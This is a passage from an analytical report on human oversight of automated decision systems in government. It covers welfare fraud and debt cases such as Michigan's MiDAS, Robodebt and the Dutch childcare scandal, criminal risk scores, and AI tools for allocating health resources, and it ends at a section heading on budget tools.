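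CSG, a consulting company that worked on the project, had suggested a different design, in which MiDAS would only recommend decisions and an examiner would review them. But examiners who disagreed with a recommendation would have needed a manager's approval, which would have made it easier to agree. CSG also advised the agency to change its culture, because staff were reluctant to find fraud when they thought it too harsh on claimants.

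### Why appeals did not stop it

Claimants in Michigan had many formal ways to challenge a decision. They could ask the agency to reconsider, go to an administrative law judge, request a rehearing, appeal to a commission and finally go to court. A federal appeals court listed these steps in its 2023 ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (FindLaw) and granted two of the agency's supervisors immunity. It reasoned that the supervisors had not violated any clearly established law, because the four remaining claimants had received notices and could have appealed before they lost any money. The court did not decide whether the notices themselves were constitutional.

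Many people did not learn of the accusation until the deadline to appeal had passed. The notices did not mention that they could appeal late if they had a good reason. Only about 7% of the accused appealed. Appeals settled 4,955 fraud cases from this period, and the other 62,784 were not appealed.

Those who did appeal usually had a good case. According to The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program*, Michigan's auditor found that computer-made fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals. These results were a clear warning about the system, but each successful appeal corrected only one case.

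The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. State and federal auditors then examined the system, a congressman demanded a full review and claimants sued. In January 2024, ten years after the system accused its first claimants, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in the last big case (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

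### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began as a pilot in 2015, looked for past overpayments of welfare benefits. It made much the same mistake as Michigan, but averaged income over a longer period. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explains that the government divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the numbers differed, the system automatically raised a debt. 526,000 people received debt notices.

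Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Their yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. They truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but averaging makes it look as if they hid A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights. Averaging works only for people with steady incomes, which people who need benefits for part of a year usually don't have.

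The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry set up in 2022, found that the method was unlawful and, as the government used it, inaccurate. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the Department of Social Services warned in January and February 2015, before the scheme started, that the plan would need new legislation. According to the Royal Commission, the proposal that went to Cabinet was misleading. The officials who could have prevented the harm were policy staff and lawyers, long before any caseworker could look at a file.

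Recipients could supply payslips to correct the calculation, ask for a review and appeal to a tribunal. But these checks put the work on the person accused, who might have to find payslips from years earlier because the scheme went back to the financial year 2010/11. The software could not make up for missing evidence either. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of business rules "with no ability to move outside of specific and defined action".

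Outside checks also failed to stop Robodebt for years. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the scheme continued despite several inquiries by oversight bodies and numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. A tribunal decision cancelling one person's debt does not change the formula for everyone else. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019.

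SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion by June 2026, when a court approved the latest class action settlement.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select applications for childcare benefit, which its staff then checked. One factor in the model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

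Staff reviewed the applications with the highest risk scores by hand. But Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that staff were given no reason for a high score. They could not tell whether the score reflected a suspicious claim for hours of care or simply the applicant's nationality. Knowing only that the risk was rated high, they might well have searched the file until they found a fault.

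The tax authority read the law to mean that parents who had broken almost any condition, for example by failing to pay a small part of the childcare costs themselves, had to repay the benefit for the whole year. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019, so parents who appealed often lost.

The model was only one of the ways parents came under suspicion. Many were suspected because the authority was investigating their childcare agency and then treated all of the agency's customers as possible fraudsters. An algorithm, or officials' excessive trust in one, can therefore explain at most part of the scandal.

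In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of more than 200 families. Affected parents, a lawyer, journalists and members of parliament then exposed more cases. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

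### Absent reviewers and reviewers who deferred

Commentators often blame such failures on the lack of a person in the process. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun sums up the Royal Commission's main message as "There should have been a human in the loop". This explanation fits the many cases in which nobody checked a decision before it took effect, including about 40,000 in Michigan. A quick check by someone free to use common sense might have stopped the Michigan agency from treating an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud.

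But Michigan's other cases show why adding a person may not be enough. Investigators took part in them, and wage averaging still produced many wrong findings. Robodebt might also have produced wrong debts with more human review, because a caseworker instructed to average income will approve an averaged debt. Staff were not entirely absent from the scheme, since Services Australia, the agency that now runs these benefits, lists a manual intervention programme among its phases.

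These investigators may have been obeying their organisation rather than deferring to a computer. People in experiments on automation bias are free to reject the advice, whereas an official may apply an unlawful rule because a manager requires it. Warning that official about automation bias would not help, because the rule itself needs to be made lawful.

The Dutch case comes closest to showing deference to the system, because staff knew it had rated a flagged application as high-risk but could not see why. However, they also had to apply a strict law and, in some periods, faced political pressure to find fraud. Separating these causes would require comparing how staff treated similar applications with and without a flag. The inquiries did not do this because they set out to establish who was responsible.

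### When the Allegheny tool showed the wrong score

A fault in Pennsylvania allowed something close to that comparison. Allegheny County introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016 for staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect. A screener records the caller's account and looks up the family's history. The tool then uses county records about the people in the report, such as earlier reports and time in jail, to produce the score from 1 to 20.

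The screener considers the score together with the other information and decides with a supervisor whether to send an investigator. For the highest scores, an investigation is the default, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close the report without one. The investigator who visits the family does not see the score, which is similar to the DWP's blind referrals.

After the launch, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so it sometimes showed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores. For each report, they could compare the displayed score, the correct score and the decision.

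Staff decisions changed after the tool was introduced, so staff were paying attention to it. If they had ignored it, their resistance to wrong scores would mean nothing. They were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

Suppose two families both receive a score of 19, but the second should have received 11 because the tool misread its records. Screeners in Allegheny County would have been more likely to close the second report, so they were not simply following the score. This was probably because they had heard the caller's account and could look up much of the family's history themselves, so an implausible score could stand out.

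This is some of the best evidence that reviewers in a working public office can catch a system's mistakes, because both the decisions and the errors were real. However, the fault did not affect reports at random, so those with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways that also affected decisions. The wrong scores were also ones that the tool had miscalculated. The study does not show how often staff noticed when a correctly calculated score overstated or understated the danger to a child.

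The result also fits the finding that staff in the same county kept much of the tool's racial disparity out of their decisions. In both cases, staff had relevant information from outside the tool and were free to act on it, whereas Michigan's investigators had decision rules that determined their conclusions. The two offices also differed in many other ways, including the kind of system and work, so the comparison does not prove that freedom and information made the difference. But it gives agencies a reason to examine both before blaming reviewers for carelessness.

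### People whom no reviewer sees

In most of these failures, a system wrongly picked people out. Welfare programmes can also wrongly leave people out, and human review is even less likely to help them. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Poverty Governance* (Sheik and Kabanda, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of how governments and aid organisations use AI to find poor people, deliver support and monitor programmes. Many of the systems estimate poverty from satellite images or mobile phone records, which can be more up to date than household surveys.

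Sheik and Kabanda conclude that AI can make targeting more accurate but may exclude people about whom little data exists. For example, a model that relies on phone records may miss a household without a phone, even if it is among the poorest in its district.

Suppose, using invented figures, that such a model selects 1,000 households for a cash payment. Officials visit all of them and correctly remove 50 that are not poor. But 200 poor households have no phone, so the model never selected them and the officials never visited them. To find them, the programme would have to visit some households that the model left out, or let people apply in person.

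The review assesses study quality more carefully than most broad reviews of AI in government. Both reviewers independently appraised the empirical studies with a standard checklist and gave less weight to the weaker ones. However, the 48 studies also include conceptual papers and earlier reviews. In addition, an accurate poverty map is not evidence that the right families received money. Sheik and Kabanda call for more evaluations of what the programmes achieve.

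## What happens when judges and police see a risk score?

Judges who see a risk score often follow its recommendation, but they also often depart from it. In the first randomised trial in a courtroom, showing judges the score moved bail decisions modestly towards the recommendation but had no measurable effect on missed court dates, new crimes or days in jail. Prison staff in Catalonia reportedly confirm almost every rating their system gives, but this alone does not show whether they defer to the system or agree with it.

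### From a criminal record to a recommendation

A pretrial score estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial. A sentencing score estimates the chance of reoffending later. About two thirds of the American counties in a 2019 survey used a pretrial tool, according to *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a widely used tool. *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (Dane County Community Justice Council, 2024) lists Kentucky, Utah and New Jersey as using it statewide. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA uses a person's age, current charge and criminal history to calculate two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one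 for new criminal activity. It also flags an elevated risk of violence. The Decision-Making Framework, a separate set of rules, then recommends conditions of release based on these results, state law, local policy and the county's resources. Two counties could therefore give different recommendations for people with identical scores.

Researchers usually judge such tools by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect tool scores 1. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reports values from 0.57 to 0.75 in 16 large studies by researchers independent of the tools' developers. At 0.65, a tool gives the higher score to the person who did not reoffend in about one pair in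 three. Fourteen of the 16 studies had a high risk of bias.

A tool can rank people well by risk and still give misleading percentages. Only two of the 36 studies in the full review checked whether predicted risks matched actual reoffending, and both tested a tool called Static-99. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. If a judge saw a risk of 19% from such a tool, the person's actual risk would be 10% on average.

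### Mock cases with faulty AI advice

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge better if they make up their minds before seeing AI advice. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases with witness statements that pointed to guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and contradicted the witnesses in the third.

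One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement first. Participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. The table shows how many participants were right in the third case.

| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | AI rating first (76 people) | Own judgement first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, without the AI rating on screen | 36.8% | 66.2% |
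| When confirming or changing the AI rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |

People who had not yet seen the wrong rating were right much more often than those who had. They lost most of this advantage as soon as they saw the rating, and the remaining gap (43.2% versus 34.2%) could easily be due to chance.

Of the 150 participants, only 25 endorsed the wrong rating, so an office would have recorded an override rate of 83%. But 67 of the 125 participants who overrode the rating chose "medium" and 58 chose the right answer, so more than half of the overrides were still wrong.

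The second experiment had 260 Spanish-speaking participants and nine cases, three of them with wrong advice. Participants gave their own judgements on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who judged before seeing the advice rated defendants incriminated by witnesses about 62 points higher than defendants cleared by witnesses. Among people who had already seen wrong advice, the difference was only 43 points. Right advice had a much smaller effect, widening the difference from 59 to 64 points. Once again, the order made no clear difference when participants had the AI's rating in front of them. About 30% of each group then got all three wrong-advice cases right.

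Asking officials to decide first may therefore achieve little if they can revise their decision after seeing the advice. Agudo and colleagues suggest using AI as a second opinion and having another person or a committee examine disagreements, but they did not test this. Their participants were laypeople judging guilt, not judges assessing risk. They cite earlier work in which laypeople and professionals behaved alike, but in the Dutch teacher experiments civil servants reacted differently from other citizens.

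People can also ignore advice almost completely. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants predicted reoffending and then saw an algorithm's prediction. They changed their own predictions in only 7% of cases. They knew the algorithm was right 68% of the time, which may have made them cautious.

### Do courts that adopt these tools lock up fewer people?

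Supporters hope risk tools will help judges release low-risk people, while critics fear the tools will widen racial disparities. *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention* (Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues, 2019) combined 22 studies covering 1.4 million adolescents and adults. Each study compared people who were assessed with a tool and people who were not. The decisions studied included detention before trial, imprisonment after conviction and release from custody.

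Adopting a tool was associated with less detention (odds ratio 0.63, p < 0.001) and slightly less reoffending (odds ratio 0.85, p = 0.020). If courts had previously detained 30 in 100 people, an odds ratio of 0.63 would mean about 21 afterwards. But neither result remained significant once Viljoen and colleagues removed the studies with a high risk of bias, so the apparent benefit depends largely on weak studies, although removing studies also makes an estimate less precise. Too few studies had examined racial disparities to draw a conclusion. A later review of 21 articles, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found little evidence that tools widened these disparities, but it also found a shortage of good studies.

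*The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* is more favourable, arguing that pretrial tools predict new crimes well across racial groups and can reduce detention when officials actually use the results. Mecklenburg County in North Carolina seems to be an example. According to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, the county released more defendants without an increase in missed court appointments or new charges. However, it had replaced an older risk tool with the PSA and changed related policies at the same time, so the PSA score may not explain these results.

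### The trial in Dane County

Dane County avoided this problem by showing the PSA to judicial officers called commissioners in a randomly selected half of first hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The commissioners chose between cash bail, which a person must deposit to be released, and a signature bond, which requires no payment, and could also set other conditions.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. They calculated the PSA's recommendation for every case, including those where the commissioner never saw it.

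| | PSA not shown | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond although the PSA recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail although the PSA recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| All decisions for cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Commissioners who saw the PSA's recommendation departed from it in about a quarter of cases. Decisions made without the PSA matched its recommendation in about 70% of cases, so seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give 70% as the rate for judges who saw the recommendation.) The share of people given cash bail hardly changed, so the score mainly affected who got it.

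The score may matter most when the arguments are evenly balanced. PBS Wisconsin reported on a hearing in which the prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail for a man accused of attacking his fiancée, and the defence wanted a signature bond. The commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the PSA, which favoured the signature bond.

Griffin and colleagues report a similar pattern in the final results. Among people with a score of 5 for new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. But the overall rate of new criminal activity did not differ significantly between the two groups (28% with the PSA and 27% without). Nor did missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

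Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County. They also estimate that the type of bail affects the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. If so, even perfect advice and perfect review could have prevented few crimes or missed hearings, though they might still have spared people unnecessary bail.

Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that the county would supply the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before the final report.

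### What would a detained person have done?

The obvious way to check an override is to see what happened next, but for detention decisions this works only for people the judge released.

| | Judge releases | Judge detains |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends release | Advice accepted, outcome known | Override, outcome unknown |
| Tool recommends detention | Override, outcome known | Advice accepted, outcome unknown |

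A court can find out how many people reoffended after a judge released them against the tool's advice, but not how many of those detained against the advice would have reoffended if released. It cannot assume that they would have behaved like released people with the same score, because the judge may have detained them for something the tool did not record, such as a threat made in court.

Researchers can compare error rates despite this gap by showing the score to a randomly chosen group of judges. Suppose, using invented figures, that each half of a trial has 1,000 people and that judges release 750 in each. Without the score, 600 of those released behave well and 150 do not, compared with 620 and 130 when judges see the score.

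Because people were assigned to the two halves at random, about the same number in each, N, would have behaved well if released. Judges needlessly detained N − 600 people without the score and N − 620 with it. N is unknown, but the difference is 20 whatever its value. The score also prevented 20 wrongful releases, so it prevented 40 errors in total.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used this reasoning in Dane County, treating cash bail as equivalent to detention. They found no significant change in errors when commissioners saw the PSA, either overall or in cases where the PSA recommended cash bail. There was therefore no sign that seeing the advice helped commissioners recognize when to reject it.

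The method assumes that the score affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. A commissioner who mentions the score in court, as in the hearing that PBS Wisconsin described, could in theory influence the defendant directly, though that effect is probably small.

Comparing commissioners with the PSA alone is harder, because the PSA never decided cases by itself. Some people given cash bail by a commissioner would have received a signature bond under the PSA, and what would have happened then is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated a range of possible results. Across that range, always following the PSA would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners' own decisions.

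Another method uses differences between judges. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants while a lenient one releases 80 of 100. Ten of the people released by the strict judge reoffend, compared with 16 of those released by the lenient judge. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict one would, six of the ten extra people released reoffend. This suggests that defendants whom only the strict judge would detain are quite risky. The comparison gives no information about people whom even the lenient judge detains.

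Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study in which Kleinberg and colleagues used such differences to compare bail judges with a machine-learning model. Judges often released high-risk people facing a minor charge and detained low-risk people facing a serious one. In simulations, following the model could have cut crime, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without increasing detention, or cut detention by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

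This does not contradict the Dane County results, because Kleinberg and colleagues used a different model and simulated what would happen if courts followed it. A judge who receives the same prediction as advice may ignore it in the cases where it would help most.

### When judges depart from the advice

Courts also need to know which offenders benefit when judges override a tool's advice. Virginia introduced a sentencing tool in 2003 to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac found that judges' departures from the tool's advice varied with offenders' age, marital status, employment and race. Black offenders received longer sentences relative to the advice, while the other characteristics were associated with more lenient sentences.

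Racial bias could explain the longer sentences, but so could facts that the researchers did not observe. Discretion seems to have corrected unfairness among child welfare staff in Pennsylvania, but this result is still a reason not to assume that it will do so elsewhere. The tool's influence in Virginia declined over time, whereas one would expect it to grow if judges gradually stopped thinking for themselves.

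Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice to divert people. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. This estimate assumes that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, so it doesn't account for anything else the judges knew.

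Some judges use their extra knowledge well. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 bail judges and found that a subset outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or violent charges. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, although such an address did little to predict risk. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a court-wide average can obscure whether individual judges' overrides help or do harm.

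### What does a 3.2% override rate mean?

Catalan prisons, which use a system called RisCanvi to assess the risk of reoffending, seem to have the opposite problem from the American courts. Agudo and colleagues cite a report by Saura and Aragó that officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, and a 2015 Catalan government evaluation in which only 18% of the inmates whom RisCanvi rated high-risk went on to reoffend. Together, these figures seem to show that officials approve bad predictions without thinking.

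They could mean that, but officials may have good reason to accept most of the system's ratings, as with the Polish employment service, especially if most are for low or medium risk. The 18% is also hard to interpret without the reoffending rate among inmates with low ratings. If that rate were 5%, a high rating would still identify people at more than three times the risk. Staff may also respond to a high rating with treatment, closer supervision or a later release, which could prevent some of the predicted offences.

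To measure deference, the prisons would need to know how often officials would agree with RisCanvi without seeing its rating. A prison could find out by hiding the rating and having officials rate a random sample of inmates themselves. If they agreed with the system in 96% of cases anyway, it would hardly be influencing them. If they agreed in 70%, as the commissioners did in Dane County, the rating would be changing or replacing their judgement in about 27 cases out of 100.

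Even if officials defer strongly to the ratings, their decisions may not have become worse, because their own judgements might have been poorer. To find out, the prisons would also have to compare outcomes for inmates whose ratings officials changed with outcomes for similar inmates whose ratings they accepted, allowing for differences in custody and treatment. Because officials change only about 32 in every 1,000 ratings, this would require data on many thousands of assessments. Testing staff on a mixture of right and wrong ratings would be quicker.

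A low override rate may also reflect how the office organises its work. When a Catalan official changes a rating, another person has to validate the change, so agreeing takes less work than disagreeing. Agudo and colleagues add that the system does not display its low predictive value, so officials probably do not know about it.

Spanish police use VioGén to rate the danger to women who have reported violence by a partner or former partner, and the rating guides how much protection they provide. If officers accept a high rating, protect the woman and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been too high or the protection may have worked. If they accept a low rating and someone attacks her, the mistake is visible. An evaluation based only on known attacks would therefore reveal ratings that were too low more easily than ratings that were too high.

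### Language models in court

Courts also use AI for work other than predicting crime. CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice, has listed 176 digital tools for courts, mostly in Europe. It reports that courts increasingly deployed language models for legal research and drafting in 2025. In *AI in Government*, the OECD expects AI to assist legal professionals, speed up procedures and help people navigate them, and calls for judicial oversight. These expected benefits are reasons to try such tools, but they do not show how well judges check the results.

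Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model as a substitute for the commissioner. They gave Llama 3, an open model from 2024, the same facts about each arrested person that the PSA uses and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Like the PSA, it would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners did. A newer model or different instructions might produce better results. The test did not show whether commissioners would have followed the model's advice or noticed its mistakes.

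Drafting is harder to evaluate than bail advice, where a missed court date is easy to record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the legal correctness of an opinion is intrinsically difficult to measure. Courts could still test judges on drafts with planted errors that experts can identify with some confidence, such as a citation to a nonexistent case or a summary that omits a party's main argument.

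## What is known about health authorities and budget offices?

Researchers know very little about whether officials improve AI advice on health resources and public budgets. The strongest field evaluation comes from Sierra Leone, where an AI tool helped more medicines reach patients. But officials changed so little of its advice that the evaluation can't show what their review added. Work on budget offices mostly describes what the tools do.

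### One decision for many people

When a health ministry divides a shipment of medicine among clinics, anything it adds for one clinic must come from another. An official therefore can't review one clinic's share on its own, whereas a judge who sees a risk score decides about one person at a time.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a tool divides 100 packs of a medicine between two clinics to minimize unmet demand. It forecasts that clinic A will need either 40 or 80 packs, with equal probability, and that clinic B will need 50. It recommends 50 packs for each. An official considers sending 70 to A and 30 to B instead.

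| What the clinics really need | Expected shortage with 50 and 50 | Expected shortage with 70 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast is right | 15 packs | 25 packs |
| B needs only 30, because a charity has supplied the rest | 15 packs | 5 packs |
| A certainly needs 80, because of an outbreak | 30 packs | 30 packs |

The override helps if the official knows about the charity, but does harm if the official is acting on a hunch. In an outbreak, both divisions leave the clinics 30 packs short, and neither is better by the tool's goal. Somebody has to decide which clinic's patients go without, and an official who only approves the finished list may not notice that there was a choice.

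Human oversight of allocation therefore has to cover the tool's goal as well as its forecasts. Choosing to minimise the total shortage means counting a missing pack of medicine in a remote village the same as one in the capital, where patients may be able to buy it elsewhere.

Explanations also differ when a ministry allocates supplies instead of deciding individual claims. A claimant who is refused a benefit gets a letter and can ask for reasons, but a patient who finds an empty shelf may never learn that a ministry made a decision. That patient would probably find Article 86 of the AI Act hard to use, because it gives a right to an explanation to people affected by a particular decision. A clinic manager could do more with an explanation. If the ministry told the manager that it expected demand for 50 packs, the manager could point out the charity's delivery. Parliament and the public need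 a different account, covering the goal, the reasons for choosing it and which districts ran short.

### Medicines in Sierra Leone

Chung, Bayoh and colleagues evaluated a tool of this kind in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026). Sierra Leone provides free medicines to pregnant women and children under five, and health facilities receive them once a quarter. Officials used to divide the stock among 16 districts largely by spreadsheet, and the districts then supplied their facilities. District pharmacists often made large adjustments because they thought the spreadsheet's estimates of facilities' needs were wrong. About 42% of facilities' requests went unfilled, even when the country had enough stock overall.

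The new tool forecasts each facility's demand for each product, then calculates how to divide the stock to minimize the expected shortage. During training, it gives more weight to facilities that are likely to run short, because forecasting errors matter less at well-stocked ones. Poorer areas often have the worst records, so the tool adjusts their forecasts towards a simple estimate based on how many people live nearby. This protects them somewhat from the bias that patchy data can cause.

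In the second quarter of 2023, the government used the tool in five districts picked by a randomised schedule, while the other 11 kept the old procedure. Nobody records the patients whom a facility turns away, so Chung and colleagues measured how much medicine patients received. They compared 312 facilities in the five districts with the 746 others, weighted so that the two groups had similar trends beforehand. Consumption was 19% higher than they estimate it would have been without the tool, which cost $30 a month to run. The government then extended the tool to the whole country.

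This is good evidence that the tool helped, but there were only five districts, so a local event in one of them could have affected the result. Higher consumption also does not directly show that people were healthier.

The study is much weaker evidence about human oversight. Planners could override the tool, but the overlap between its recommendations and the final allocations ranged from 0.89 to 1, where 1 means no difference. Chung and colleagues present this as high compliance and as one reason for the national roll-out. As with the low override rates in the Polish employment service and Catalan prisons, planners may have agreed with the tool or simply deferred to it. Pharmacists readily changed the old spreadsheet's figures, which suggests that they were not simply deferring to a computer but doesn't settle the question.

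The evaluation compared the tool with the old spreadsheet, and people reviewed the allocations from both. No district used the tool without review, so the tool might have achieved the 19% alone. To find out, the government could use the tool's allocations unchanged in some randomly chosen districts and let planners adjust them in others. Facilities would also have to record the requests they could not fill.

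A system in Thailand leaves more of the choice to officials. Songserm, Pitakaso and colleagues (2026) built it for a health region of 4.6 million people and describe it in *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It offers 127 ways to divide money between nutrition, mental health, risky behaviour and accident prevention. None can be improved on one goal, such as total health, without doing worse on another, such as equality. Officials choose between them, taking into account priorities that the model leaves out. This at least makes the value judgement visible, although few committees will read 127 options, and whoever shortens the list has a lot of influence.

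The main reported benefit, 34.1% more healthy life saved than under past budgets, comes from a simulation. The system would prevent the loss of 847,293 years of healthy life, which is also 34.1% of the region's yearly loss in these four areas, so the percentage may be a share of the burden and not an improvement on past budgets. Songserm and colleagues also report a 12-month pilot in which a composite health score rose and 91% of stakeholders accepted the system, but acceptance doesn't measure whether officials chose well from the options it offered. The safety checks blocked 47 harmful options, but this figure combines automatic limits with expert review, so it doesn't show how many the experts caught.

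### Elected officials and health policy

Governments also use AI to inform policies such as lockdowns and vaccination. Campbell (2026), in *Impact, use, and implications of artificial intelligence in public health decision making*, searched three databases for studies from 2014 to 2024 in which AI informed decisions by elected officials or governing bodies. Only seven studies qualified out of 13,239 records, and all were about COVID-19. None compared decisions made with and without AI or evaluated outcomes.

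Campbell separates tools that analyse data from those that recommend a particular action. In three of the seven studies, AI mainly supplied information, with little record of how it influenced policy. This makes human oversight difficult to study, because a governor who reads a forecast and then consults advisers, mayors and hospital managers leaves no record comparable to the override left on file when a caseworker rejects a fraud flag. Campbell places a study of a Saudi app for movement permits and quarantine among those with a closer link to policy, but notes that the study did not specify which policies the app informed.

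In Canada, software screened the large volume of research on COVID-19 vaccines to build a library for the national advisory committee on immunisation. To find out whether the software was missing important papers, someone would have had to check a random sample of those it rejected. The same kind of check would be needed to find poor households that a targeting model never selects.

Campbell's search covered only English-language publications and excluded conference papers, and governments may use AI without publishing anything about it. Finding only seven studies is therefore evidence that researchers have documented little, but not that governments rarely use AI.

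An older review, *Research agenda for using artificial intelligence in health governance* (Ramezani, Takian and colleagues, 2023), is broader but even less informative about effects. The reviewers read 143 articles in full and excluded 79, leaving 64. They list what AI might do for almost every part of a health system, from financing to the supply of medicines, but do not count how many of the articles evaluated a tool in real use. Some of their sources have little to do with health, such as a conference paper on regulating carbon capture that they cite for several statements about what AI can do for health governance. The review is useful to health authorities as a catalogue of ideas, but it does not show that the benefits it lists are proven.

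### When past spending stands for need

Health systems also use AI to choose people for programmes, and a badly chosen proxy can make the selection discriminatory. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examines the best-known case, software that picked American patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The software used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with similar illnesses, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

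Reviewing the selected patients would probably not have revealed the problem. Suppose two people are equally ill, but one will cost $10,000 and the other only $7,000 because she lives far from a hospital and rarely gets treatment. A programme that accepts everyone with a forecast cost above $9,000 takes only the first. A nurse who checks the accepted patients finds them all ill and has no reason to object. The forecasts may even be accurate. To find the fault, someone has to compare the scores, including those of the people the programme left out, with a measure of health such as the number of chronic illnesses.

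Researchers have since tried many ways of reducing such bias. In *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 studies, of which 30 reported success, three reported failure and two reported no effect. However, all 35 used existing records, and none tested its method in a working clinic. Each study used its own definition of success, and none asked patients or other stakeholders how large a reduction would matter. Failed attempts may also have gone unpublished.

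Three of the four studies that removed characteristics such as race from the model reported success, as did four of the five that included them. Both approaches can work in different settings, but an agency can't tell from these counts which one suits its own programme.

Three studies changed what the model predicts, the obvious remedy when spending is a poor measure of need. Two reported success. Gadhoumi and colleagues list the third, by Obermeyer and his team, as showing no observable effect. This is surprising because that study is best known for tracing the bias to the choice of target, and it should not count as evidence that changing the target fails.

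The review appeared in June 2026 but only covers research up to November 2022, because Gadhoumi and colleagues wanted to examine the period before language models became common. It therefore cannot show whether these methods work for newer systems.

### What health planners can learn from doctors

Researchers know more about how doctors use AI advice on individual patients. In 11 of the 57 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, clinicians' trust matched how well the AI performed, and relevant, good explanations were among the things that helped. In one experiment that mixed right and wrong recommendations, clinicians with explanations were better at accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. But three of the 11 studies found over-reliance or similar biases, particularly when an explanation was very reassuring or time was short.

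Other factors may matter more than explanations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of similar research, found that the most consistent influences were whether the advice was correct and what clinicians already thought of AI.

The warning about time pressure probably applies to health planners, who may have to approve thousands of quantities before the lorries leave. The benefits are less likely to apply. A doctor can compare an explanation with a scan or examine the patient, but a planner who reads that the rainy season raised a clinic's forecast can only check more figures, unless there is time to telephone the clinic. Even in hospitals, a formal overseer may contribute little. *Redefining intelligence* (van Voorst, 2025) describes staff who knew they were responsible for checking an AI system but trusted it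 naively and did not understand how it worked.

### What budget tools do and who checks them

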